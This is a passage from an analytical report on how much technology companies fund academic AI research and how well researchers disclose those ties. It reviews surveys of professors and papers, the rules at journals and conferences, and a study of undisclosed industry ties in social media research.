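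Even the higher figures are small relative to the companies' revenue. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion. OpenAI's $50 million university programme equals about 0.1% of that.

OpenAI's programme is large by the standards of university research funding. Its full value is more than a quarter of the $188 million in recorded business funding for academic computing research in the United States in fiscal 2024, although not all of it is cash and some of the partners are abroad. That $188 million averages only about $277,000 for each of the 681 universities in the full survey, compared with $3.3 million for each founding partner in OpenAI's programme. Some departments get far more than $277,000 from companies, but few would consider $3.3 million a minor sum.

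## How many researchers are funded, and by which companies

About two thirds of the professors who published at a leading language-technology conference in 2022 had received company money at some point in their careers. Only about one in ten papers at leading AI conferences lists a company among its funders. The figures are compatible because the first counts any company money a professor has ever received, while the second counts only the funding for a single paper.

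No public register records company grants to academics, so researchers estimate how common they are. Some read professors' CVs and websites, and others search the acknowledgements of published papers. The main counts of both kinds end in 2022 or earlier, before the commercial boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### Professors at four universities

In about 2020, Abdalla and Abdalla listed 267 tenured or tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched the professors' websites for grants or awards from large technology companies, and counted a professor as funded if they had received one at any point in their career.

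Abdalla and Abdalla classed 14 companies as Big Tech: Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Element AI, Facebook, Google, Huawei, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Samsung and Uber. They chose the companies through discussions and a vote that included people outside the project. The list omits Adobe, Cisco, Oracle and Sony, among others, so a professor whose only company grant came from Cisco counts as having no Big Tech money.

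Of the 149 professors whose funding could be determined, 77 (52 percent) had received money from at least one of the 14 companies. The other 118 had published too little about their funding to be classified. The share for all 267 professors would therefore be between 29 percent, if none of those 118 had Big Tech money, and 73 percent, if all of them did.

The true figure is probably not near either end, but it could be above or below 52 percent. It could be lower because a faculty award is an honour as well as a source of money, so winners have a reason to mention it, and professors with sparse websites may have won fewer. It could be higher because some professors may prefer not to advertise their ties, and because Abdalla and Abdalla treated published CVs as complete, so a professor who left a company grant off her CV counts as unfunded.

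The table gives the results by group. The last row is the total minus the AI professors. The last column gives a range because some people's funding sources are unknown and may include Big Tech.

| Computer science professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as share of known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
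| With an AI ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| Not working on AI | 29 | 37 | 66 | 44% | 22–72% |

The share rises to 58 percent both among professors who had published on AI ethics and among AI professors generally, so the data give no sign that companies singled out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla emphasise the figure for ethicists, though they included the AI group to check for such targeting. The gap between AI professors and their colleagues in other areas is also based on only a few dozen people, and it could disappear if the unknown cases were resolved.

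Professors counted as part of the ethics group if they had written at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. The group therefore includes machine learning researchers with a single paper on fairness. It leaves out philosophers, lawyers and sociologists because they work in other departments, so the survey doesn't measure how many full-time AI ethicists take company money.

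Abdalla and Abdalla also used a wider measure, which adds company funding during graduate school and any past work for one of the companies, including internships and consulting. By that measure, 84 percent of the professors with known histories had a tie (125 of 148). The share was 88 percent for AI professors and 97 percent for those with an ethics paper (32 of 33). If the ethics group had ties at the same rate as AI professors in general, the expected number would be 29, three fewer than the actual count.

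The wider measure counts an internship 20 years ago the same as a current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla worry that repeated, friendly contact with companies makes people more likely to adopt the companies' view of ethics. They don't claim that an old fellowship consciously biases a professor. Mohamed Abdalla discloses in the paper that he once interned at Google, so he would also count as having a company tie.

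They also searched *Nature* and *Science* for opinion pieces on AI and society published after 2015. Of the 17 they found, 10 (59 percent) had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to one of the companies. One such author was enough for a piece to count, so the percentage is a poor guide to how many individual authors had ties.

### Authors at a language-technology conference

Mohamed Abdalla later helped to lead a survey that reached beyond elite American and Canadian departments. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) sampled authors at the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference on language technology. The team picked one author at random from each paper, without repeating anyone, for a total of 701 people. Five team members then looked for each author's CV or website.

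European privacy law required the team to tell the people it was studying. Nine asked to withdraw, and the team removed another 11 whom it could not reach by email, leaving 681. Of the professors in this group with information online, 66 percent had received a grant or award from a company. The share was 72 percent in the United States, 69 percent in China and 38 percent in Europe.

Abdalla and colleagues' figure differs from the 52 percent in the earlier four-university survey partly because they counted grants from any company, while that survey counted grants from only 14. Their survey also covered only people who had just published on language technology, which companies were keen to use, whereas the earlier one included professors of subjects such as theory and databases.

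The treatment of missing information probably inflated the 66 percent figure. Annotators were told to mark experienced professors who listed no grants as "unknown", on the assumption that anyone with 20 years in the job must have won some, and these professors were excluded from the calculation. A professor who mentioned a Google award in a short biography therefore counted as funded, while an experienced colleague with an equally short biography and no award to mention was left out.

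Abdalla and colleagues don't report how many professors the 66 percent is based on. Students made up about 37 percent of the sample and people affiliated with companies about 30 percent, so the number of professors was probably around 200 or fewer. The European group may have included only a few dozen. If it contained 40 professors, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. Even then, there would probably be a gap with the United States, but its size is uncertain.

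To test the annotations, another person independently labelled 20 of the authors. The two sets of labels agreed 85 percent of the time on whether someone had any company grant, but only 54 percent of the time on the exact list of companies. Because the sample was so small, the true rate of agreement on whether someone had a grant could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 97 percent. When the annotators disagreed, it was usually because one had found a grant that the other had missed, so the survey probably missed some grants. The share of professors with company money is therefore more reliable than any ranking of the companies that gave it.

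Among students with information online, 74 percent had either won a company scholarship or interned at a company. The share was 81 percent in the United States, 75 percent in China and 65 percent in Europe, a smaller regional gap than among professors. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that younger European researchers may be moving closer to industry, though they call for more evidence. A simpler explanation is that the student figure includes internships, which are paid jobs, while the professor figure doesn't. European students may intern at the same companies as American students even if European professors don't receive more grants.

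### Papers that name a company funder

Counting papers avoids the problem of incomplete CVs, because many papers list their funders. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) uses Scopus, a large database of academic publications that extracts funders' names mainly from acknowledgements. It covers ten leading conferences, two each for general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language technology, and web search and information retrieval. Gnewuch and Ruas left out NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, because they could not match it in their version of Scopus.

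To identify the companies among 78,333 funder names, one person checked the 4,206 most frequent names, which cover 74 percent of all mentions of funding, and identified 382 as companies. Merging variants such as "Amazon" and "Amazon Research" left 216 companies. Software then searched the rarer names for close matches to those 216. This method misses a company that funded only a handful of papers, unless its name resembles one on the list.

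Gnewuch and Ruas counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit, although their paper's title refers to Big Tech. Their results therefore cover company funding in general, and a narrower list of funders, like the one used for the four universities, would give lower figures.

The share of industry-funded papers rose from 0.6 percent in 1998 to 4 percent in 2016 and 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. For 2018 to 2022 as a whole, Gnewuch and Ruas give the following numbers of papers:

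| Funding named in the paper, 2018–2022 | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 9.6% |
| Public or non-profit funders | 25,190 | 50.6% |
| None | 19,820 | 39.8% |
| Total | 49,811 | 100% |

The formula printed in the paper adds together the percentages for the five subfields, which would make the overall share several times too high. The raw counts give 9.6 percent, which fits the yearly figures, so the error seems to be in the formula and not in the results.

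Public money is far more common than company money even in these commercially important fields. In the wider set of papers that Gnewuch and Ruas examined, the three most frequent funders were the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme and the main British and German funding bodies for engineering and science. Company funding was most common in language technology (11 percent of papers) and machine learning (10 percent). More than half of machine learning papers named no funder.

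Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that the fall after 2020 may have happened because companies published less at conferences and more on their own websites or as preprints (papers posted without peer review). That would explain a drop in papers by company employees better than a drop in papers by professors with company grants, since professors still need conference papers for their careers. Companies may also have cut their grants during the pandemic and the downturn that followed. Or conferences may have grown faster than company funding, which could lower the share of funded papers without lowering their number.

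All these shares are lower bounds because authors sometimes forget to name funders or choose not to, as Amazon's award terms allow. Scopus also makes mistakes when it extracts funders' names. Gifts of computing time or access to models may not appear in the acknowledgements.

### How both figures can be right

Suppose a professor wins ten grants over a career, and each has a 10 percent chance of coming from a company. The chance that all ten come from elsewhere is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 percent. The chance of at least one company grant is therefore:

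1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If professors had each won ten grants, and each grant had a one-in-ten chance of coming from a company, 65 percent of them would have had company money at some point. That is almost exactly the share in the ACL survey. The figure would be 41 percent with five grants each and 88 percent with 20. Older professors are more likely to count as funded because they have had more time to win a company grant.

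This calculation assumes that every professor is equally likely to get a company grant, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that half of professors never apply to companies, and the other half get a fifth of their grants from them. Companies would still supply a tenth of all grants, but only about 45 percent of professors would ever have received one. For that share to reach 66 percent, company grants would have to be more common than acknowledgements suggest, or spread across more professors. Both are plausible, because a small gift can easily go unmentioned in a paper.

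The calculation also shows why surveys of whole careers can understate differences between regions. If each professor has had ten grants, the 72 percent of Americans who have ever had company money would imply that companies supplied 12 percent of all American professors' grants. The 38 percent in Europe would imply just under 5 percent. On these assumptions, the American rate per grant was about two and a half times the European rate, although American professors were a little under twice as likely to have ever had company money.

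Businesses paid for 4.8 percent of American university research in computing in fiscal 2024, according to the federal survey. Counting all the money in the two other survey columns that could include company gifts would raise the share to about 10 percent. So although company money reaches most professors in language technology, it pays for only a small part of academic computing research.

### Which companies give most

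Google comes first in every count that ranks company funders. Abdalla and Abdalla found that, of the 77 professors at the four universities with any Big Tech money, Google had funded 44 and Microsoft 25. The published totals for Microsoft and IBM each differ by one from the sum of the four universities' figures, which is too little to change the top two places.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave 18 percent of the company grants that Abdalla and colleagues recorded in the ACL survey. IBM gave 11 percent, Microsoft 8 percent and Amazon 7 percent. The order was different for employment, with Microsoft employing 17 percent of the company-affiliated authors in the same sample, Alphabet 10 percent and Meta 8 percent. A company can therefore have a large presence at a conference mainly through its own staff, without being the largest source of grants.

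*Big Tech and research funding* (Ahmadov, 2022), a master's thesis from Lisbon, searched the acknowledgements of papers from all academic fields and identified 20,268 that named Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Facebook or Netflix as a funder. Google and Microsoft were named far more often than the others. Ahmadov presents the ranking as approximate. The figures for the top four companies add up to only about half of the papers, probably because the ranking left out many variants of the companies' names.

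A newer count, *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (Belay, Hussen and colleagues, 2025), covers a much smaller field. It includes 1,902 papers from 2005 to 2025 on language technology for African languages, 412 of which name supporters in their acknowledgements. The US National Science Foundation appears in 52 papers and Google in 47. OpenAI, which barely appears in the older counts, is second among companies with 21.

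Belay and colleagues counted computing time and access to models as support, alongside money. That may explain OpenAI's high position, since researchers who test its models need access to them. Their count may also understate Google's role, because Google.org co-founded the Lacuna Fund, a charitable fund for datasets, which appeared in 25 papers.

The table compares the four counts. Each column measures something different, so only the order within a column is meaningful. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

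| Company | Professors funded at four universities, to about 2020 | Share of company grants to ACL 2022 authors | Papers in all fields naming it, to 2022 (Ahmadov) | African-language papers naming it, 2005–2025 (Belay and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google/Alphabet | 44 | 18% | 5,026 | 47 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 8% | 4,015 | 10 |
| Amazon | 14 | 7% | 877 | 6 |
| IBM | 13 | 11% | – | – |
| Facebook/Meta | 13 | – | 474 | 6 |
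| Nvidia | 9 | – | – | 10 |
| OpenAI | – | – | – | 21 |

Gnewuch and Ruas also compared companies' shares of industry funding between 2018 and 2022. They say a few large companies, mostly American and Chinese, dominate the commercial side of AI research.

### Is company funding concentrated?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage share and so gives large companies extra weight. A market with a single company scores 10,000, and one with 100 equal companies scores 100.

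For the four largest funders in the ACL survey, the calculation is:

18² + 11² + 8² + 7² = 324 + 121 + 64 + 49 = 558

The remaining 56 percent of grants came from other companies. If each of them gave very few, the index would stay near 560. The index would be highest if these companies were as large as possible without overtaking Amazon. Eight companies with 7 percent each would add 8 × 49 = 392, bringing the total to about 950.

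An index between 560 and 950 is low. It would result from about 11 to 18 companies of equal size. The merger guidelines that American antitrust agencies issued in 2023 treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. By number of grants, academics in language technology had many company funders to choose from.

The index is higher for the four universities, between about 1,060 and 2,280 depending on how many professors the eight companies outside the top six funded. This is partly because the survey recorded only 14 companies, and leaving out the many smaller funders makes the large ones look more dominant. But Google's lead was also greater at these universities than among the ACL authors.

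Neither survey recorded the value of grants, so the concentration of money is unknown. It could be high even though the index based on the number of grants is low. Alphabet had given more than twice as many grants as Amazon in the ACL survey, but in the five 2025 programmes whose cash value can be estimated, Amazon provided about $18 million and Google about $10.6 million. If Amazon's grants in the ACL survey had been ten times the size of everyone else's, Amazon would have supplied 43 percent of the money, and the index by value would have passed 2,000.

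An average across a whole field can also hide specialities with very few funders. For example, a professor who needs early access to one company's chip has to apply to that company, even though a professor of machine translation might apply to a dozen.

Many professors also receive money from more than one company. At the four universities, the numbers of professors funded by each of the top six companies add up to 118, but only 77 professors had any Big Tech money, so those professors had funding from an average of at least 1.5 companies each. Having several funders may make a professor less dependent on any one company, but it doesn't help if the companies share an interest, such as avoiding regulation.

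### Which universities and regions receive the money

Among professors with known funding, 61 percent at MIT had received Big Tech money, compared with 56 percent at Stanford, 53 percent at Toronto and 40 percent at Berkeley. Each figure is based on 32 to 45 people, so the differences are only suggestive. Berkeley also had the most professors whose funding was unknown. Abdalla and Abdalla warn that the four universities belong to an elite where funding and computing power are concentrated, and that the results don't apply to academics in general.

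Personal and local connections seem to affect whom companies fund. Nvidia had funded five professors at Toronto but none at MIT. Abdalla and Abdalla note that the faculty of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, had included the head of Nvidia's AI research. This may partly explain the difference, although five professors are too few to establish a pattern.

Distance has a similar effect on joint papers. Abdalla and colleagues found that Microsoft collaborated especially closely with the University of Washington, also in the Seattle area, and Salesforce with Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, where Salesforce has its regional headquarters. They also cite Ahmed and Wahed's earlier finding that large companies worked mostly with universities ranked in the world's top 50.

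The figures for individual professors exclude money given to a whole institution. Industry provided about a third of the Vector Institute's funding, but a professor there with no company grant of her own would count as unfunded. So would a professor without a grant at any of the nine universities in Amazon's fellowship programme. Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that researchers may feel pressure not to offend a company that supports their department.

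Abdalla and colleagues suggest that Europe's lower share of funded professors may reflect differences in culture or in how countries govern research. Eligibility rules may also matter. Google's $100,000 awards for assistant professors and Amazon's AI fellowships, both from 2025, went only to American universities. If earlier programmes had similar limits, European professors would have had fewer chances to apply. They may also have had less need for company money if public grants were easier to get, but the survey didn't record public grants.

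Research on African languages depends heavily on supporters from other continents. The main exception among the leading funders was South Africa's National Research Foundation, which appeared in 42 papers. Google appeared in more papers than the foundation, which suggests that a company can be a major funder of a small field with grants that would make little difference to a large one. Belay and colleagues counted 26 supporting organisations in 2016 and 165 in 2024, as the field grew.

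### Papers with company co-authors

Company employees write papers with academics much more often than academics name companies as funders. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers published in the ACL's conferences, workshops and journals between 2000 and 2024. They found that 27.65 percent had at least one author who listed a company affiliation. The yearly share stayed below 25 percent from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36 percent in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024.

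A count of industry-affiliated papers can't show how many academics received company money. At the two language-technology conferences that Gnewuch and Ruas studied, 11 percent of papers from 2018 to 2022 named a company funder. About a third of papers at each conference had a company author over the longer period that Bosten and Kleinberg covered.

Even counts of affiliations vary widely. Abdalla and colleagues found company authors on only 14 percent of papers in 2022, less than half the share Bosten and Kleinberg found for that year using the same online archive. Abdalla and colleagues searched only for the 100 largest technology companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, which left out private companies such as OpenAI. Bosten and Kleinberg searched for company names and common business abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH", and covered a narrower set of venues.

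The higher figure is probably more accurate for the main conferences. When Abdalla and colleagues chose one author at random from each ACL 2022 paper, about 30 percent of those authors worked for a company, so at least that share of the papers had a company author. The real share was probably higher, because a random choice often misses the only company employee on a paper.

Companies concentrate on the most prestigious venues. At EMNLP, another leading language-technology conference, 35 percent of papers in Bosten and Kleinberg's data had a company author, compared with 18 percent at workshops. Poleg's chart *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors*, based on a much broader index of AI articles, shows company researchers on only a small minority of them up to 2025. A reader who follows only the top conferences would overestimate how much AI research involves companies, though those conferences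 also publish much of the work that other researchers build on.

Only 1,574 of the 16,226 papers with a company author in Bosten and Kleinberg's data had no authors from outside industry. The other 14,652, a quarter of all the papers they studied, were written jointly by company employees and researchers at universities or other non-commercial institutions. Many of those academics may never have received a company grant, in which case a survey of funding would record them as having no tie to industry.

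## Disclosure rules and unreported ties

Readers mostly learn about a researcher's company ties from the researcher. Journals and conferences ask authors to declare these ties, but authors have to remember them, think them relevant and choose to report them. One research team compared the declarations in social media research with other public records and found that about half of the papers in leading journals had an author with a recent tie to a technology company, but only a fifth contained any sign of one.

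Some of those ties were slight, such as a paper written with a company's employee a few years earlier. But public records missed most of the company funding that the team could check against CVs. No one seems to have made an equivalent comparison for AI papers.

### What journals ask

In a competing-interest statement, a paper's authors declare ties that could bias them. This statement is separate from the list of the work's funders. If a professor spent Google's money on a different project, Google would belong in the competing-interest statement but not in the list of funders.

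Journals differ in how many years of past ties authors must disclose. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, report a period of three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. PLOS's *competing interests* policy, which covers a large group of open-access journals, also sets the period at five years.

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, requires authors to declare ties from the three years before the work began, according to its *Competing Interests* policy. If a study takes two years to carry out and publish, its authors may have to declare a gift that is five years old when the paper appears. They must also declare older ties that people could reasonably think influenced the work. Springer Nature sets no minimum amount, because any figure would be arbitrary. It suggests that authors consider whether an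 undeclared interest could embarrass them if it came out after publication.

Springer Nature's disclosure rules mainly cover organisations that could gain or lose financially from the paper, which leaves a lot to the author's judgement. A professor who has received a gift from Google could reasonably leave it undisclosed in a paper on the history of mathematics, but not in a paper comparing chatbots. Much AI research falls between these cases.

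Medical journals have standardised their disclosure questions more than AI conferences, which each have their own rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires authors to use a single disclosure form at all its member journals, as explained in its *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*.

### What AI conferences ask

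NeurIPS has the most demanding rule of the leading AI conferences compared in this section's table. Its *Funding Transparency Statement* requires authors whose papers are accepted to list all outside support for the work. They must also list any financial relationship from the 36 months before submission, whatever the amount, that people might think influenced what they wrote. The rule covers donated hardware and cloud computing, which the federal survey of university research probably misses.

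ICML, another large machine learning conference, requires disclosure earlier but has a less precise rule. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, authors must disclose financial conflicts when they submit a paper. ICML's example is company funding for work that evaluates or promotes the company's own product. The rule doesn't specify how many years back to disclose, so authors have to decide whether an old gift still matters. The final version of an accepted paper must include a brief statement of relevant conflicts and financial support.

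The disclosure goes to ICML's programme chairs and an integrity chair, who may pass on limited details, but reviewers don't normally see it. ICML also tells authors to leave acknowledgements and grant numbers out of their submissions, because reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper. Anonymity makes it harder for reviewers to favour famous authors, but it also means they may judge an evaluation of a Google model without knowing that Google paid for it.

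Bosten and Kleinberg wrote in 2025 that the association behind the language-technology conference ACL had no mandatory conflict-of-interest statement for authors in its code of ethics. ACL's publication ethics policy does require authors to disclose relevant affiliations and relationships when they submit, but these disclosures are confidential. The organisers can use them when choosing reviewers. Bosten and Kleinberg's complaint still stands for readers, who can't see the disclosures in the published paper.

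Readers can find out which companies sponsored the conference more easily than which companies funded the authors, because ACL promises in its sponsorship policy to always acknowledge its financial supporters and disclose the benefits they receive. The policy also bars sponsors from any say over papers, invited speakers or awards.

FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, once planned the most detailed disclosure rule. Its 2022 *funding sources disclosure* policy required authors to acknowledge funding that directly supported their research. FAccT said that from 2023 authors would also have to declare financial interests from the previous 36 months and state each funder's role in designing the study, collecting and analysing the data, preparing the manuscript and deciding to submit it. Most other disclosure rules cover only whether a company paid, not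 its role in the research.

The current guide is much weaker. For the 2027 conference, FAccT (2026) makes both the competing-interest statement and the acknowledgements optional. Every author must include a statement about the use of generative AI in writing the paper, which covers even using a chatbot to correct grammar, but does not have to disclose laboratory funding from the chatbot's maker.

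Conferences have more precise rules about reviewers' personal connections than about their funding. ACL treats reviewers as conflicted if they share an employer with an author or have worked with, supervised or studied under one in the past five years. ICML considers employers and collaborators from the past three years, as well as family ties and doctoral supervision. Neither list includes grants from an author's employer, though ACL also covers any other circumstance that could cause bias, and ICML lets people enter conflicts that its definitions omit. A professor with a new gift from Google could therefore review a paper by Google's researchers unless she decided that the gift was a conflict.

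### Following one gift

Suppose Google gives an American university $60,000 in 2025 as an unrestricted gift for a professor's work on language models. She spends it on a doctoral student. In 2026 she submits a study that compares Google's chatbot with its rivals. None of the gift paid for the study.

The university already has the gift in its fundraising records. It also requires the professor to report outside financial interests related to her research, but these are mainly her own income and investments. Under the US Public Health Service's rules, which apply to research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), researchers must report more than $5,000 a year from one company. For publicly traded companies, that figure includes the value of any shares. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has long used a threshold of $10,000.

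Google's gift doesn't count towards either threshold, because Google paid the university. If Google had paid the professor $12,000 for related consulting, she would have had to report it. The rules therefore cover a small personal payment but not a much larger gift that keeps her laboratory running. That makes sense if the concern is personal enrichment, but a professor may care more about her laboratory than about consulting fees. Universities can add stricter questions.

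The public sees few of these reports. A university with NIH funding must reveal a senior researcher's financial interest, on its website or on request, only if it decides the interest could directly and significantly affect the NIH-funded research.

When a professor applies to NSF for a grant, she must list her other research support. NSF uses the list to check that she has time for the project and that nobody else is already paying for it, but doesn't publish it. The list would include a research contract with Google but not a true gift, because federal guidance exempts resources that come with no expectation of anything in return, including time or particular research. Awards are harder to classify when the company expects regular updates from winners, as Amazon does.

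The rules on foreign gifts don't apply to a $60,000 gift from Google, an American company, but an NSF-funded university would have to report the same gift from Huawei. Section 117 of the Higher Education Act wouldn't require this for the $60,000 alone, because it covers foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more from one source in a year. But the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires NSF-funded universities to report money from China and a few other countries to NSF, with a threshold of $50,000. Congress was worried about foreign governments, so neither law covers an American company's interest in the results.

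The table shows where the $60,000 from Google would appear. The entries for the conferences and *Nature* apply if the professor submits her chatbot study there and follows the rules.

| Record | Does the gift appear? | Who can see it? |
|---|---|---|
| University's gift records | Yes, though perhaps under the name of a donor-advised fund | University staff |
| Google's list of award winners | Yes, if it was a faculty award, but without the amount | Anyone |
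| Federal survey of university research | Only within a total for all "other sources" | Anyone |
| Professor's report of financial interests | Normally no | University staff |
| NSF list of other support | Normally no | NSF |
| Reports of foreign gifts | No | – |
| NeurIPS paper | Yes | Readers |
| ICML paper | Yes, if she judges that it could seem to influence the work | Chairs, then readers |
| ACL paper | Yes, if she judges it relevant | Conference organisers |
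| FAccT paper | Only if she chooses | Readers |
| *Nature* paper | Yes | Readers |

In American medicine, by contrast, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires drug and medical device companies to report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals. The government publishes the reports in a searchable database called Open Payments. The reporting threshold started at $10 for a single payment, or $100 in total over a year, and rises with inflation. A patient can look up research funding as well as a lunch that a drug company bought for their doctor.

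The main difference is that companies have to report each payment to Open Payments, whether or not the doctor thinks it relevant, so outsiders can check a medical paper's declarations against the database. The database has gaps, such as leaving out most laboratory scientists, and a payment listed there doesn't show that the doctor changed a prescription or a finding. But nothing like it exists for technology companies' payments to computer scientists, so anyone checking an AI researcher's declarations has to piece the ties together from other sources.

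### Ties in social media research

Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined industry ties in 295 social media research papers by 1,210 authors, published in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. For each author, they looked for years in which the person had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from one of them, or collaborated with their employees. All four companies own social media platforms (Microsoft owns LinkedIn). The data came from OpenAlex, an open index of academic work, and from the companies' own award announcements. The team checked every funding and employment tie by hand against other sources.

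A paper counted as having a disclosable tie if at least one author had a connection within the journal's period for declaring interests. A tie to any of the four companies counted, even if the paper was about a competitor's platform.

| Sign of a company tie | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| An author who works for a company | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| A tie visible anywhere in the paper | 20% |
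| A disclosable tie in the paper or in public data | 49% |

About 145 papers had a disclosable tie, of which about 59 disclosed one and roughly 86 did not. The 49 percent figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of 43 to 55 percent.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues found disclosable ties for 42 percent, or about 95, of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests. By the team's standard, these declarations were wrong or incomplete, though some of the papers did mention the tie elsewhere, for example in the funding section.

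Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no clear sign that disclosure had improved over time. Papers that disclosed a tie and papers that didn't had a similar mix of employment, funding and collaboration ties, so authors weren't simply declaring grants and leaving out joint papers. Authors with ten years of industry funding or collaboration disclosed it in an estimated 58 percent of papers, about six percentage points more than authors with one year. The interval for that difference runs from −2 to 14 points, so there may be no difference.

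### A few authors with many ties

Only 21 percent of the authors had ties to a company. Fourteen percent had ties to Meta, 8 percent to Google, 6 percent to Microsoft and 1 percent to X. Seven percent had ties to more than one company.

Half of the papers can have ties when only a fifth of the authors do, because one author is enough. If every author had a 21 percent chance of a tie, and the chances were independent, the share of three-author papers with at least one tie would be:

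1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.51

The real papers didn't all have three authors, and some people wrote several of them. But the calculation shows why finding company ties in half of the papers doesn't mean that half of the field has them.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also measured how unevenly the ties were spread among authors. They counted company-years, so an author with support from both Meta and Google in one year had two. The average per author was 1.27 and the maximum was 33. The top 10 percent of authors held 79 percent of the total, or about ten company-years each.

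The Gini coefficient for company-years was 0.919, on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Much of this inequality arises because most authors had no ties. If the 21 percent with ties had all had the same number of company-years, the coefficient would still have been 0.79.

It is possible to work out roughly how unequal the tied authors were among themselves. With 79 percent of authors at zero, the overall coefficient equals 0.79 plus 0.21 times the coefficient for the tied group. That gives:

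(0.919 − 0.79) ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.61

Inequality among authors with ties was substantial, though less than 0.919 suggests. Some of it must reflect career length, since a professor with a 30-year career has had more time to accumulate company-years than a new doctoral student. Company-years also measure how long a relationship lasted, not how much money changed hands, so a year with one joint paper counts as much as a year with a million-dollar grant.

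Prominent authors were the most likely to have ties. Authors with three or more papers in the collection probably had at least one tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that few fully independent researchers regularly publish about social media in these journals. That may be true, but the measure would produce some of this pattern anyway. People who write more papers have more co-authors, so they are more likely to have written with someone at Meta or Google even if neither company singled them out.

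### Were the authors breaking the rules?

Collaboration was the most common kind of tie, and also the kind authors have most reason to think they needn't declare. Suppose an academic wrote a paper on medical images with a Microsoft engineer in 2021, took no money, and published a study of Twitter in *Nature* in 2023. Under Bak-Coleman and colleagues' definition, the second paper would have a disclosable tie.

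Springer Nature's policy doesn't make clear whether that author should have declared anything. Authors must report funding, employment, shares and fees involving organisations with something to gain or lose, as well as "professional interests" that could bias the work. The policy explicitly mentions previous joint papers only as a reason for editors to recuse themselves. Someone could read it carefully and honestly decide that one old paper with a Microsoft engineer didn't need to be declared.

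The rules have also changed. In 2020, Science's *Authorship Form and Statement of Conflicts of Interest* had boxes for funding "for this study" and for consulting or board positions in the previous three years. It also had a general instruction to disclose funding that readers might see as a source of bias, but no five-year period. PNAS's *Editorial & Journal Policies* that year required authors to disclose any association that people could reasonably see as a competing interest. Its 48-month limit applied to reviewers who had worked with the authors.

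Bak-Coleman and colleagues give one disclosure period for each journal, citing policies consulted in 2025 and 2026. If they applied those periods to every paper, some older papers may have followed the rules in force when they were published. The 49 percent is better read as the share of papers with a recent company connection that a reader might want to know about. The share that broke a rule is probably lower, and a count limited to funding and employment would estimate it better.

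Public data can also undercount ties, because they don't reliably include unrestricted gifts, shares, consulting or seats on company boards. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated how much funding they were missing by reading the CVs of the academics who edited the papers. Published funding statements or company announcements showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded one of these editors. Meta accounted for 61 percent of the missing years and Google for 32 percent.

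The 14 percent refers to years of funding, so it does not imply that the true number of tied papers is seven times higher, which would be impossible anyway. If Google funded an editor for seven years and only one year was public, a search would miss six years of funding but could still find the editor's tie. The estimate suggests that a search of published papers can miss a lot of company money, though it comes from a small group and its interval runs from 5 to 25 percent.

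Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe their statistical models in detail but have withheld their data and code to avoid identifying people. Outsiders therefore can't check the individual ties or see how many were trivial in the 95 papers that declared no competing interests.

Their own declaration is unusually detailed. Jevin West was named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but says he received no funding from it, and Google and Meta paid for accommodation at conferences that some of the team attended. West and Carl Bergstrom belong to a research centre that has received money and cloud credits from Microsoft. It is hard to say which of these would count as a tie in their own study, especially the money that went to a centre rather than a person.

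### Editors and reviewers

Company ties were also common among the papers' editors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and found ties for 34 percent of these editors, compared with 21 percent of authors. Some of the gap may exist because the team also searched the editors' CVs, not only the public data.

Among papers with an academic editor, about 35 percent had an editor whose tie fell within the journal's disclosure period, and none of the published papers mentioned the tie. The editors may still have declared these ties to the journals. Springer Nature, for example, requires editors to declare competing interests and may exclude them from handling a paper, but a declaration to the journal needn't appear in print.

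The editors with company ties also handled papers by their recent coauthors. These made up 11 percent of the papers they handled, only about six, but each was a conflict of interest whether or not a company was involved. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no such case among editors without company ties.

Reviewers are usually anonymous, but the journals named 82 who had agreed to it, across 49 papers. Of these reviewers, 30 percent had ties recent enough to disclose. Reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical.

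Bak-Coleman and colleagues combined all three groups to estimate that 79.9 percent of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. They start with 194 papers that had a known author or editor tie. For the other 101, they assume two anonymous reviewers, each as likely to have a tie as the named ones. The chance that at least one of the two has a tie is:

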